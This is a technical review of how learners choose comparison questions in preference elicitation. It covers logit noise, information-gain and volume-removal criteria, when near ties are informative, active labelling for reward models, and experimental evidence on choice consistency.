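# Query difficulty in preference elicitation: the tradeoff between informative and easy questions

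## Comparisons, utilities and noisy answers

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone wants by asking them questions. One common kind of question is the comparison, in which the respondent sees two options and picks the better one. Economists use comparisons to put a value on travel time or states of health, and AI developers use them to train robots and language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that people generally find comparisons easier to give than ratings. But each answer carries little information, and respondents have limited time and patience, so a program that learns from comparisons gains a good deal from choosing the next one well. This is difficult because the comparison that is most informative in theory may be one the respondent can hardly answer.

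*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the tradeoff with a household robot that picks up plates from a kitchen table and has to learn how fast its user wants it to move. At the start, every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s would cut this range in half if the answer were reliable, because someone who wants a speed below 5 should pick 4.9 and someone who wants a higher speed should pick 5.1. But the two speeds look the same to a person, so the answer will be close to a guess. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with a car that merges into traffic at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. Both examples are thought experiments.

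### Utility and the logit model

To describe the problem exactly, one needs a number for how good each option is by the respondent's own preferences. This number is the option's utility (roboticists usually call it the reward). Most work on the subject assumes that utility is a weighted sum of the option's features:

U(A) = w₁x₁(A) + w₂x₂(A) + …

The learner knows the features x and has to find the weights w, which represent the respondent's preferences. In the running example of *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026), the options are journeys, and the features are travel time, cost and the number of interchanges, which all normally have negative weights. For a robot, the features might be its speed along a path and its distance from obstacles. The utility difference between two options is U(A) − U(B).

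A weighted sum can represent preferences that are not linear in the measured quantities, because the designer chooses the features. Suppose that the user of the plate-carrying robot has a favourite speed, and that utility falls by 0.1 times the square of the gap between the actual speed and the favourite. Expanding the square gives a weighted sum of the speed and the speed squared, plus a constant that cancels in any comparison. A user whose favourite is 8 m/s then prefers 5.1 m/s to 4.9 m/s by a utility difference of 0.12. A more restrictive assumption is that the weights exist before anyone asks about them and do not change. Kaufmann and colleagues cite psychological research in which people often construct their preferences while answering, so the method of asking affects the result.

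People do not always pick the option with the higher utility, so the learner also needs a noise model, a rule that gives the probability of each answer from the utilities. By far the most common is the logit model:

P(respondent picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [U(A) − U(B)]))

Here β is the rationality coefficient, a positive number that sets how reliably the respondent picks the better option. With β = 1, the respondent does so 52% of the time when the utility difference is 0.1, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3. At a difference of zero, the respondent is equally likely to pick either option. Under this model, errors are most common in near ties, which are comparisons whose two options have almost the same utility for the respondent. The user who would like 8 m/s picks 5.1 over 4.9 only 53% of the time. Even someone whose favourite is the maximum, 10 m/s, picks 5.1 only 55% of the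 time.

One way to derive the formula is to assume that the respondent perceives each utility with a random error and picks the option that seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), the result is exactly the logit formula. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that this model is called the Bradley–Terry model in statistics when the options come in pairs, the multinomial logit in economics, and the Boltzmann distribution in machine learning. They also list alternatives with other error distributions. The logit model is popular partly because its algebra is convenient, which is no evidence that people err in this way.

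### One quantity with several names

Choice modellers, the economists and transport researchers who analyse survey choices, call β the scale. In *Nested logit*, Hess (2026) gives the variance of an error with scale μ as π²/(6μ²), so doubling the scale halves the standard deviation of the error. Some authors instead divide the utility difference by the noise, σ, which gives the same model with β = 1/σ. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026), a paper on the Bradley–Terry–Luce version, uses this form and notes that the choice becomes certain as σ shrinks towards zero, while every answer approaches 50/50 and carries no information about utility differences as σ grows without limit. Robotics papers call β a "temperature", which is confusing because a higher temperature in physics means more randomness, while a higher β means less.

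*Scale and rate heterogeneity in the EQ-5D-5L valuation*, which studies how people value health states described by a standard questionnaire, treats scale as sensitivity to differences in value. With a larger scale, small differences have a greater effect on the log-odds of a choice. The log-odds are the logarithm of P/(1 − P), and in the logit model they equal β times the utility difference. A respondent with a high scale therefore reacts to differences that another respondent would miss.

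Researchers can estimate only the product of β and the weights from a person's answers. Someone with β = 10 and a utility difference of 0.1 behaves like someone with β = 1 and a difference of 1, since both pick the better option 73% of the time. Large estimated weights can therefore mean strong preferences or little noise, and the choices alone cannot separate the two. Researchers deal with this by fixing one quantity by convention. According to Hess, choice modellers usually fix the scale of the error and estimate all the weights, though they can equally fix the weight on cost at −1 and estimate the scale. Robotics researchers commonly limit the length of the weight vector instead. Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating β on its own requires calibration questions, for which the researcher already knows the utilities.

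Whether two options are a "near tie" therefore depends on β as well as on the difference in their utilities, because the reliability of an answer depends on the product of the two. A difference of 0.1 is small when β is 1 and considerable when β is 10.

### What one answer does to the learner's beliefs

The learner keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights, called the posterior once it takes some answers into account. After each answer, the learner updates this distribution using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each possible set of weights by the probability that a respondent with those weights would have given that answer, then divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to one.

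In the robot example with β = 1, suppose for simplicity that the user's favourite speed is 2, 4, 6 or 8 m/s, each with probability 25%. The table compares two possible questions. The first offers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s, and the user picks 5.1. The second offers 2 or 8 m/s, and the user picks 8.

| Favourite speed | Before asking | Chance of picking 5.1 over 4.9 | After the answer "5.1" | Chance of picking 8 over 2 | After the answer "8" |
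|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 25% | 47.0% | 23.5% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 4 m/s | 25% | 49.0% | 24.5% | 23.1% | 11.6% |
| 6 m/s | 25% | 51.0% | 25.5% | 76.9% | 38.4% |
| 8 m/s | 25% | 53.0% | 26.5% | 97.3% | 48.7% |

To calculate the last entry with one more digit than the table shows, we divide 0.25 × 0.9734 = 0.24335 by 0.5, the sum of the four products in that column. This gives 0.4867, or 48.7%. Both questions split the range of favourite speeds at 5 m/s, and before asking, the learner gives either answer to either question a probability of one half. Yet the answer about 2 and 8 m/s changes the posterior a lot, while the answer about 4.9 and 5.1 m/s hardly changes it.

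Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits. For a set of possibilities with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log₂ p. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time has 0.29 bits, because one can nearly always guess the result, and a coin with two heads has 0. Four equally likely favourite speeds have 2 bits, the same as two fair coins. The answer "8" reduces this to 1.48 bits, while "5.1" reduces it only to 1.999.

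### The active-learning loop

In active learning, a program selects which examples to have labelled so that it needs fewer of them. For comparisons, the learner starts with a distribution over the weights and scores every candidate question with an acquisition function. The respondent answers the highest-scoring question, and the learner updates the distribution and repeats the process. Methods differ in their acquisition function, which may score a question by how unpredictable its answer is (uncertainty sampling), the share of hypotheses the answer is expected to rule out (volume removal), or the expected fall in entropy (information gain).

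The implementation in Bıyık and colleagues approximates the posterior with a set of sampled weight vectors, because the computer cannot handle it exactly. In the simulations, it searches a pool of 500,000 ready-made questions. It looks only one question ahead, because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general. Both this paper and the 2020 article by Bıyık and colleagues also allow a penalty for each question, which could represent the respondent's time. The loop then ends when no remaining question is useful enough to outweigh its penalty.

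The loop uses the noise model to predict the answers from which the acquisition function computes its scores, and again to update the learner's beliefs once the real answer arrives. It also assumes that each answer depends only on the current question and the respondent's weights, which leaves out the possibility that respondents tire or get better at the task as they answer more questions.

### Two ways for options to tie

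The speeds 4.9 and 5.1 m/s tie because they are almost the same. Two quite different options can also tie when their advantages balance. Consider a traveller for whom each minute of travel lowers utility by 0.05 and each pound spent lowers it by 0.25. A direct train that takes 60 minutes and costs £20 has a utility of −8, as does a direct train that takes 90 minutes and costs £14. The traveller can easily tell the two trains apart but has no reason to prefer either.

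In the weighted-sum model, the utility difference is the sum of the differences in the features, each multiplied by its weight. It can be close to zero because all the feature differences are small, or because large ones cancel. Under the logit model, only the total counts, so the model predicts the same rate of errors in both cases. For the learner, however, they are different situations:

- Nearly identical options tie for practically everyone, and the learner can see this from the features without knowing anything about the respondent. Hardly any answer to such a question can teach it much.
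- Options whose advantages cancel tie only for people with particular weights. If each pound costs a second traveller 0.5 units and not 0.25, the cheaper train is ahead by 1.5 and this traveller picks it 82% of the time. The learner cannot tell in advance which traveller it is dealing with, and that is why the question is worth asking. A traveller who is known to be indifferent has in effect revealed a price for time, here £6 for half an hour.

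Researchers do not always keep these apart. Bıyık and colleagues distinguish "uninformative" questions, whose options are identical, from "challenging" ones, whose options differ but are equally good. In their example of a challenging question, however, the options are equally good under every set of weights the learner is considering. If utility is a weighted sum of features and those sets of weights point in enough different directions, only options with the same feature values can be equally good under all of them. The example therefore fits two robot movements that look different to a person but have the same feature values. It does not fit the two trains. The user study in the 2019 paper came closer to the distinction by asking participants both whether the choice had been easy and whether they could tell the options apart. A person facing the two trains might well answer no to the first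 question and yes to the second.

A respondent may also fail to choose because the options seem impossible to compare, which is different from a tie. Some interfaces provide separate buttons for "equally good" and "incomparable". Kaufmann and colleagues report that researchers commonly treat "equally good" answers as a 50/50 preference and drop "incomparable" answers from the data.

The arithmetic so far assumes the logit model, and whether real respondents behave this way near a tie is an empirical question. They might make more or fewer errors than the formula predicts, they might slow down, and two trains might be harder to choose between than two speeds even at the same utility difference. A separate design question is how a learner should pick comparisons whose answers are both informative and likely to be right. The learner's noise model may also be wrong. If the user whose favourite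 speed is 8 m/s really has a β of 0.25, that user will pick 2 m/s over 8 m/s in 29% of cases. A learner that assumes β = 1 will cut the probability of the true hypothesis from 25% to about 1% after such an answer.

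## How much an answer teaches, and when that favours near ties

Suppose a household robot's user either likes speed (a weight of +1) or dislikes it (a weight of −1), the learner thinks both equally likely, and β = 1. The robot shows two movements that differ in speed by 0.1, 1 or 3 metres per second and asks which one the user prefers. This difference is the question's feature contrast, x. The user tends to pick the faster movement if they like speed and the slower one if they dislike it, so the learner expects each answer with 50% probability whatever the contrast.

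| Contrast x | Chance that the user picks the better movement | Uncertainty sampling: entropy of the predicted answer | Volume removal: share of probability removed | Entropy of the answer for a user whose weight is known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1 bit | 50% | 0.998 bits | 0.002 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 1 bit | 50% | 0.84 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 3 | 95% | 1 bit | 50% | 0.28 bits | 0.72 bits |

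Uncertainty sampling gives all three questions the same score because it depends only on how well the learner can predict the answer. Volume removal also scores them equally, because it measures how much probability an answer removes before the learner rescales what is left to add up to 1. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5. If x is 0.1 and the user picks the faster movement, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of "likes speed" by 0.525 and that of "dislikes speed" by 0.475, which leaves 0.2625 and 0.2375. These add up to 0.5, so the answer has removed half of the probability. Rescaling then gives 52.5% and 47.5%. If x is 3, the products are 0.476 and 0.024, which also add up to 0.5, but rescaling gives 95% and 5%.

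With two options, the volume-removal score is 2P(1 − P), where P is the learner's predicted probability of one of the answers. Like the entropy of the predicted answer, it is highest at P = 50% and falls symmetrically on either side. The two rules therefore rank two-option questions in the same order, and can differ only when a question has three or more options. Both are sensible if respondents never make mistakes, because the answer to a question with a 50/50 prediction then halves the remaining possibilities.

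Only information gain distinguishes the three questions in the table, and the differences are large. A single answer at x = 3 makes the learner 95% sure of the weight's sign. To become equally sure with x = 0.1, the learner must keep asking until one answer has come up 30 more times than the other, which takes about 540 questions on average.

### The learner's uncertainty and the respondent's

The last three entropy columns of the table are related. Information gain, the expected fall in entropy, also equals a difference between two uncertainties about the answer:

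information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H(answer) is the entropy of the answer as the learner predicts it. H(answer | w) is the entropy that remains once the respondent's weights w are known, so it measures the noise in the respondent's choice. At x = 3, the difference is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72 bits. A question scores well when the learner cannot predict the answer but a respondent with any particular weights would answer consistently.

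Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used this form of the score because it takes much less computation. With the original definition, the learner must update its posterior for every possible answer to every candidate question, which means a million updates for a pool of 500,000 comparisons. The rearranged formula needs only the current posterior. They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement because it looks for the question on which the plausible hypotheses disagree most. To apply it to preferences, they treated each pair of options as a single item and had the learner classify the sign of the utility difference.

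Houlsby and colleagues also explain why uncertainty sampling goes wrong. An older method called maximum entropy sampling drops the second term of the formula. Its inventors proposed it for problems where the measurement noise is the same everywhere, so the second term is constant and dropping it does no harm. In classification the noise varies, and Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which the method repeatedly picks points near the decision boundary or in very noisy regions. The noise also varies in comparisons under the logit model, where the second term falls from 1 bit at an exact tie to almost 0 when one option is far better.

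The decomposition also applies to other kinds of question. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses it to choose which pair of variables to ask an expert about when reconstructing a causal graph. Each pair has three possible answers, and the score again subtracts the expert's noise from the uncertainty of the prediction. In all these cases, the subtraction is only as accurate as the noise model, because the learner computes the respondent's uncertainty from that model rather than observing it.

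### Identical options and the evidence from robots

The weakness of volume removal is worst when the options are identical. In a 2019 paper, Bıyık and colleagues proved that no question can score higher under volume removal than one with identical options. With K options, the score is 1 minus the sum of the squared predicted probabilities of the answers. Its maximum is 1 − 1/K, reached whenever all K answers are equally likely, as they are when the options are the same. Under information gain, the same question scores zero, the lowest possible value.

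The published proof mistakenly squares the answer probabilities before averaging over the weights, while the formula that the program optimises averages first. Identical options reach the maximum under both versions. But a question that every respondent would answer with certainty scores zero under the proof's version, while under the program's formula it is another global optimum, as the paper correctly notes in its example.

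Volume removal had worked well in earlier robotics research, even though the best question by this score is worthless. Bıyık and colleagues explain this by the difficulty of the optimisation. The search for the best pair of movements has many local optima, and the program usually stops at one of those instead of finding the worthless global optimum.

Information gain and volume removal were compared in simulations of four tasks: an abstract linear system, a car in traffic, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot, a mobile machine with one arm, reaching for something among obstacles. Each task used 100 randomly drawn sets of true weights. Success was measured by the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and samples from the posterior, which is 1 when the directions match exactly. The learner improved faster with information gain in all four tasks, whether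 or not the simulated users could answer "about equal". Information gain also led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially among the early questions, but only slightly fewer than questions picked at random. The simulated users answered according to the noise model that the learner assumed, so these results show how the rules compare when that model is correct.

The user study had 15 participants for the car and the tossing robot, both in simulation, and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. Each then answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. After every question they rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer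 pairs they could not tell apart among these questions, and the difference was significant for the car and the tossing robot.

At the end, participants saw two movements, each optimised for the weights that one of the rules had learned, and on average they preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers left the Fetch robot out of this test because the optimisation would have taken too long. The samples are small, but the results agree with the theory, and the final preference shows that information gain improved the learned weights as well as the experience of answering. The only comparison was with volume removal, which has a known defect, so the study supports information gain over that rule but does not show that people find information-gain questions easier than random ones.

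The 2019 paper claimed to prove that choosing questions one at a time by information gain comes close to the best possible sequence, but the longer article that Bıyık and colleagues published in 2020 states that information gain has no such guarantee. The amount learned does show diminishing returns for a fixed list of questions, but the proof would need a stronger property that covers questions chosen based on earlier answers. Volume removal does have a guarantee, but only for the probability removed before the learner rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, so it implies little about learning.

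### How informative is a near tie?

Many researchers recommend asking about near ties, and in some problems they are right, even though near ties look useless in the example with weights of +1 and −1. Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely an answer determines an unknown number, helps explain why. If a learner has n independent answers, each with Fisher information I, the standard error of a good estimate is about 1/√(nI).

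Take a single unknown weight w and a question with contrast x, and let β = 1. The probability of picking A is p = 1/(1 + exp(−wx)). Let y be 1 if the respondent picks A and 0 otherwise, so that the logarithm of the answer's probability is

y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

If w changes slightly, p changes at the rate xp(1 − p), and the expression above therefore changes at the rate x(y − p). Fisher information is the average square of this rate. Since the average of (y − p)² is the variance of a yes-or-no answer, p(1 − p), the result is

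I = x² p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 50% and favours near ties, while x² favours large contrasts, because a change in the weight alters the utility difference more when the options differ more. With a single weight, the learner cannot maximise both, because a larger contrast also moves the options further apart in utility and makes the answer more predictable. For a true weight of 1, the two factors combine as follows.

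| Contrast x | Chance of picking the better option | p(1 − p) | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.249 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.09 |

If u is the utility difference wx, the information is u²p(1 − p)/w². It peaks where its derivative with respect to u is zero, which gives u(2p − 1) = 2, so u ≈ 2.4 and p ≈ 92%. Somebody who knew the weight could therefore predict the most informative answer 92% of the time. A near tie at x = 0.1 provides about 1/176 as much information. Uncertainty sampling does as badly as possible here, because if the learner already knows that the weight is positive, the only question with a 50/50 prediction is one with x = 0, where the options are identical and the answer provides no information.

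The information falls beyond x = 2.4, whereas in the +1/−1 example a larger contrast is always better because the learner needs only the weight's sign. A contrast of 6 almost certainly reveals that sign, but it hardly helps to tell a weight of 1 from a weight of 2, because respondents with either weight nearly always pick the same option.

The result changes when the learner can alter the utility difference without altering the contrast. Suppose the traveller again chooses between a 60-minute train for £20 and a 90-minute train at a lower price. The learner knows that each pound is worth 0.25 units of utility and wants to find the weight on a minute of travel time, whose true value is 0.05. The contrast in time stays at 30 minutes while the learner varies the discount on the slower train. In the formula, x² is now a constant, 30², so only p(1 − p) matters and the best question is an exact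 tie, which occurs at a discount of £6. A discount of £15.60 would make the answer 92% predictable and provide only 31% as much information, so the learner would need more than three times as many answers for the same precision.

Whether near ties are the most informative questions depends on what the learner is estimating and what it can vary. They are the best questions for locating an indifference point at a fixed contrast, and nearly the worst for measuring a single weight. A learner that has to estimate both the indifference point and how sharply choices change around it needs questions of intermediate difficulty. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) gives the D-optimal design for this purpose, which minimises the volume of the joint confidence region for the two unknowns. It uses two kinds of question, with predicted probabilities of 17.6% and 82.4%. The right questions depend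 on the values the learner is trying to find. If choices change twice as sharply, the two kinds of question have to lie half as far from the indifference point.

Vision scientists face a similar conflict between a precise measurement and a tolerable task when they look for the faintest image a patient can make out. *ASTEROID* describes a tablet test of depth perception in which the patient picks one of four places on the screen. Its designers calculated that the measurement is most precise when patients answer 68% of trials correctly, or 66% if they have lapses on 3% of trials. They worried that failing so often would discourage children. Two established tests aim for about 78% and 85% correct. One difference is that each trial has a right answer, whereas a traveller at the indifference point has no better option to find.

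### Large differences that cancel

If the learner can vary both the time and the price, it can ask a more informative question than the tie at 30 minutes. A train that takes 60 minutes longer and costs £12 less is also an exact tie for this traveller, but both differences are twice as large, which multiplies the Fisher information by four. Under the logit model, the most informative near ties are therefore those in which large advantages on each side cancel out.

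*Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (2019) turns this into a selection rule. The learner estimates a respondent's ideal point in a space of items by asking which of two items is closer to it. Information gain cannot exceed the entropy of the predicted answer, so the learner considers only questions whose two answers it predicts to be equally likely. Among these, it picks the one that tests the direction in which it is most uncertain about the ideal point. The paper proves a lower bound on the information gain from such questions. The bound increases with this uncertainty and with the reliability of the answers, and approaches the maximum of 1 bit as either grows without limit.

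An approximation by Houlsby and colleagues shows how much the choice among 50/50 questions matters. They assume normally distributed errors instead of the logit model, and a posterior that is roughly normal. If σ is the standard deviation of the learner's beliefs about the utility difference, measured in units of the respondent's noise, the information gain of a question with a 50/50 prediction is about

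1 − C/√(σ² + C²), where C ≈ 1.04

This gives 0.005 bits for σ = 0.1, 0.28 bits for σ = 1 and 0.67 bits for σ = 3. A wider contrast increases σ, because uncertainty about a weight then has more effect on the utility difference.

If people make more errors when the trade-offs are large, these calculations overstate what the learner gains from a wide contrast.

### Why the questions get harder

A learner that starts with easy questions usually cannot keep asking them. In the slower-train example with a time contrast of 30 minutes, suppose the learner at first considers every indifference point from £0 to £20 equally likely and asks about a discount of £10. A traveller whose indifference point is near £0 will almost certainly accept, and one near £20 will almost certainly refuse. Averaged over the range, the traveller picks the worse option 25% of the time, and the answer provides 0.26 bits of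 information.

After more questions, the learner has narrowed the range to £5–£7 and asks about £6. Its prediction is again 50/50. But the discount is now within £1 of the traveller's indifference point, so the utility difference is at most 0.25. The traveller picks the worse option 47% of the time, and the answer provides 0.004 bits of information.

The decomposition of information gain explains the change. In both cases the entropy of the predicted answer is 1 bit. For the early question, the traveller's own uncertainty accounts for 0.74 bits, and the other 0.26 bits are ignorance that an answer can reduce. For the later question, the traveller's uncertainty accounts for 0.996 bits, which leaves only 0.004 bits to learn. Once the posterior is narrow, all the remaining hypotheses give nearly the same probability of each answer. If the learner still cannot predict the answer, the question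 is therefore a near tie for the respondent too.

Switching from uncertainty sampling to information gain does not remove this effect, because no discount would make the remaining hypotheses disagree strongly. The learner could instead compare journeys that differ more. If one train takes five hours longer and costs £60 less, the difference in time is ten times larger. This makes up for the range being ten times narrower, so the answer again provides 0.26 bits. This works only if such journeys exist and a minute is worth the same on a long delay as on a short one. In practice, the available options limit how much the journeys can differ, so eventually all the remaining questions are hard.

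Mathematical work on finding a threshold shows how much this slows learning. In the standard problem, set out in *Algorithmic Connections Between Active Learning and Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2015), the learner picks points on an interval one at a time and receives a noisy label for each. The probability of one label passes through 50% at the threshold, and a number k describes how quickly it moves away from 50% on either side. For k = 2, which fits the logit model, the change is proportional to the distance from the threshold. *An Analysis of Active Learning With Uniform Feature Noise* (2015) reports the best achievable errors after n labels, which Castro and Nowak derived in 2007. They are proportional to n^(−1/(2k−2)) if the learner chooses the points and to n^(−1/(2k−1)) if the points are random.

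With k = 2, a learner that chooses its questions has an error proportional to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many questions. With random questions, it would take eight times as many. If respondents never made mistakes, one more question would halve the range. These rates apply to a learner that does not assume a particular curve for the answer probabilities. If the curve is known to be logit, random questions also give an error proportional to 1/√n, and choosing questions well reduces the error only by a constant factor.

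### When every comparison has to be right

So far the goal has been to estimate the weights accurately. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) instead aim to predict correctly which option the respondent prefers in every pair of a given collection. Their application is the reward model that AI developers train to score a language model's responses. Human annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model should put each pair in the right order.

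Zhao and Jun object that recent methods for choosing these pairs borrow classical design criteria that do not fit the goal. D-optimal designs minimise the volume of the confidence region for the weights, and G-optimal designs minimise the largest variance among the predicted utility differences. Both depend on how wide the confidence intervals are but not on where they lie. Suppose the learner estimates one utility difference as 3 ± 2 and another as 0.2 ± 0.5. A G-optimal design would concentrate on the first because its interval is four times as wide. But that interval runs from 1 to 5, so the order of the two responses is already settled. The second interval runs from −0.3 to 0.7 and includes zero, so the learner still needs labels for that pair.

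Their simpler algorithm asks about the pair with the most "remaining uncertainty", which they define as the half-width of the confidence interval minus the absolute value of the estimate. In the example, this is −1 for the settled pair and 0.3 for the near tie. Like uncertainty sampling, the algorithm favours near ties, but only those the learner has not yet measured precisely.

How much this helps depends on the collection. Zhao and Jun analyse a case with d pairs that share no features, so labels for one pair give no information about the others. The utility difference is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is a small number ε. The number of labels a pair needs grows as the inverse square of its utility difference. A rule based on interval widths spreads its labels almost evenly and needs about d/ε² in total, whereas the remaining-uncertainty rule needs about d + 1/ε². For ten pairs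 and ε = 0.1, the totals are about 1,000 and 110 labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the number of labels any method needs to get every order right with high probability. Their more elaborate algorithm re-optimises the allocation of labels in rounds and drops pairs whose order is clear. Ignoring logarithmic factors and constants, the main term in its label count is at most 2.8 times the bound if no utility difference is greater than 3, and at most about 51 times the bound if differences can be as large as 6.

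These results are consistent with the finding that near ties provide little information. In the case with d separate pairs, the learner queries the near tie because the goal includes ordering that pair and no other question would help. This takes a very large number of labels, and it is debatable whether they are worth collecting. Putting a near tie in the wrong order lowers the respondent's utility by only ε, yet the goal treats this mistake as seriously as one about two responses that are far apart. Zhao and Jun defend the goal by arguing that a reward model should rank all the responses correctly, including those that are not the best. The theory also assumes that each new label for the same pair is an independent draw from the noise model, which is doubtful if the same annotator gives them all.

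They tested the remaining-uncertainty rule on Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. A fixed language model turned the text into features, and the learner fitted only the weights on those features, requesting labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, the rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives. A D-optimal method did well early but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually almost caught up. In a second test, the learned weights were used to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and two larger reward models judged the choices. The results favoured the new rule throughout, though some confidence intervals included zero. The dataset has one fixed label for each pair, so neither test shows what happens when a learner asks people about the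 same near tie repeatedly.

Zhao and Jun tested the more elaborate algorithm on artificial data with 100 pairs and 15 features. The utility differences were between 0.61 and 1 for 60 of the pairs and between about 0.045 and 0.09 for the other 40. These 40 near ties all varied along the same two directions in feature space. After 20,000 labels, this algorithm had settled the order of more pairs than any of the five alternatives, and uncertainty sampling had settled by far the fewest. Uncertainty sampling had used most of its labels on the near ties, which revealed little about the other directions, so the confidence intervals for many of the easy pairs were still too wide to settle their order.

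## Error rates and consistency when two options are nearly equal

The logit model predicts that people make more errors when two options are nearly tied. Testing this requires counting errors, which is hard because preference questions have no objectively right answer. Researchers have repeated the same question, estimated the respondent's utilities from other choices, or given the respondent a target to aim for, but each method also picks up something besides errors.

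### Asking the same question again

Suppose someone picks the better option with probability p each time, independently of their earlier answers. Two answers to the same question then differ with probability 2p(1 − p). A person who errs 10% of the time gives two different answers in 18% of cases, and a person choosing between exactly tied options does so in 50%. A researcher can therefore work out the error rate from how often answers differ, without knowing the person's preferences.

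To find the point at which people are indifferent between accepting and refusing a bet, Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, repeatedly offered people the same bet and recorded how often each person accepted. Each bet gave a set chance of winning one sum and otherwise losing another. *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964) describes this as perhaps the first laboratory measurement of utility and states its assumption: people take the better option more than half of the time, and exactly half of the time if they are indifferent. People are therefore least consistent at indifference by definition, but the experiment could still show how gradually acceptance changes as a bet improves. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, cite the experiment as early evidence that errors become more common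 as two options get closer in value.

More recent studies have asked people the same moral questions repeatedly. Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants in ten separate sessions which of two patients should receive a kidney. On average, participants changed their answers 10–18% of the time. The studies had fewer than 50 participants each, so Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger one.

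Their participants compared hypothetical patients who differed in up to eight features, such as the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add and the years already spent on the waiting list. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session, with the features in a new order and the patients on randomly chosen sides of the screen so that participants would not recognise the repeats. In two of the six, one patient had the advantage on seven features and the other on one. In the other four, both patients had the same number of advantages, either two or four.

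Keswani and colleagues counted how often participants departed from their own most common answer to a comparison. The average was between 6% and 20%, and it was higher for the four evenly balanced comparisons. These rates are not directly comparable to the 50% error rate that the logit model predicts at a tie, because this measure treats whichever answer a participant gave more often as the usual one. Participants answered each repeated comparison about six to ten times. Someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from their more common answer, on average, in only 34% of cases with six answers and 38% with ten. An average of 20% is therefore more than halfway from perfect consistency to coin tossing.

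A changed answer is also not necessarily an error, since people can change their minds. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logit model to each participant's answers from each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models' predictions matched. Some participants seemed to simplify their decisions over time by relying on fewer features, while others changed in no clear direction. Disagreement between sessions thus combines noise with real changes in how participants weighed the features. Repeating a question within a session gives a cleaner measure of noise, though participants are then more likely to remember their first answer.

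People who take part in repeated sessions may also be unusual. Of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results cover only those 404. If careless respondents tend to drop out, the study understates how often a typical respondent changes an answer.

### Estimating utilities from other choices

Repeating a question shows whether a respondent switches, but the researcher has to estimate separately how close the two options were for that respondent. One can do this by fitting the respondent's weights to one set of choices and using them to calculate the utility difference in another. If the researcher used the same choices for both, an accidental switch would push the estimated difference towards zero, so switching would seem more common near ties even if it was not.

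Keswani and colleagues fitted each participant's weights to the comparisons that participant saw only once, then calculated the utility differences for the six repeated ones. The share of answers matching the participant's usual answer fell by an average of 4.3 percentage points for each unit closer to a tie (p < 0.01). If the logit model is right, the decline is steeper near a tie than this average shows. The model predicts that the chance of picking the better option falls by 23 points as the difference shrinks from 1 to 0, but by only about 1 point as it shrinks from 5 to 4.

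Economists call the utility difference the strength of preference. In *Choice consistency and strength of preference*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2021) split choices between lotteries in the same way and found that people were less consistent when the estimated difference was small. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to 103 students in Zurich in the 2025 experiment. The students chose between the lotteries in each of 37 pairs four times, with other questions in between. Another 20 pairs appeared once, and the researchers used these to estimate each student's attitude to risk.

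In 81% of cases, students picked the same lottery all four times. Pairs with larger average utility differences produced more consistent answers, with a correlation of 0.71 across the 37 pairs (p < 0.001). The result held whichever of two common utility functions and two forms of noise the researchers assumed.

The relationship is much weaker for an individual student and pair, where the estimated utility difference explains only about 5% of the variation in consistency. Some of the remaining variation is due to chance, because four answers give only a rough measure of a person's consistency. Errors in the estimates also weaken the relationship. If a pair is estimated to be an exact tie but the true difference is 1, all four answers will agree 29% of the time under the logit model, compared with 12.5% at a real tie. Pairs wrongly estimated to be tied therefore make people look more consistent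 near a tie than they are.

### Is utility difference enough?

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 students in Los Angeles ten questions about lotteries, three times each, with other questions in between and no warning about the repeats. They had classed four questions as "hard" because neither lottery was clearly better. On each of these, between 39% and 51% of the students changed their answer at least once, compared with at most 6% on each of the other six. The "hard" label predicted these changes well even after the researchers controlled for differences in expected utility, which had little predictive power of their own.

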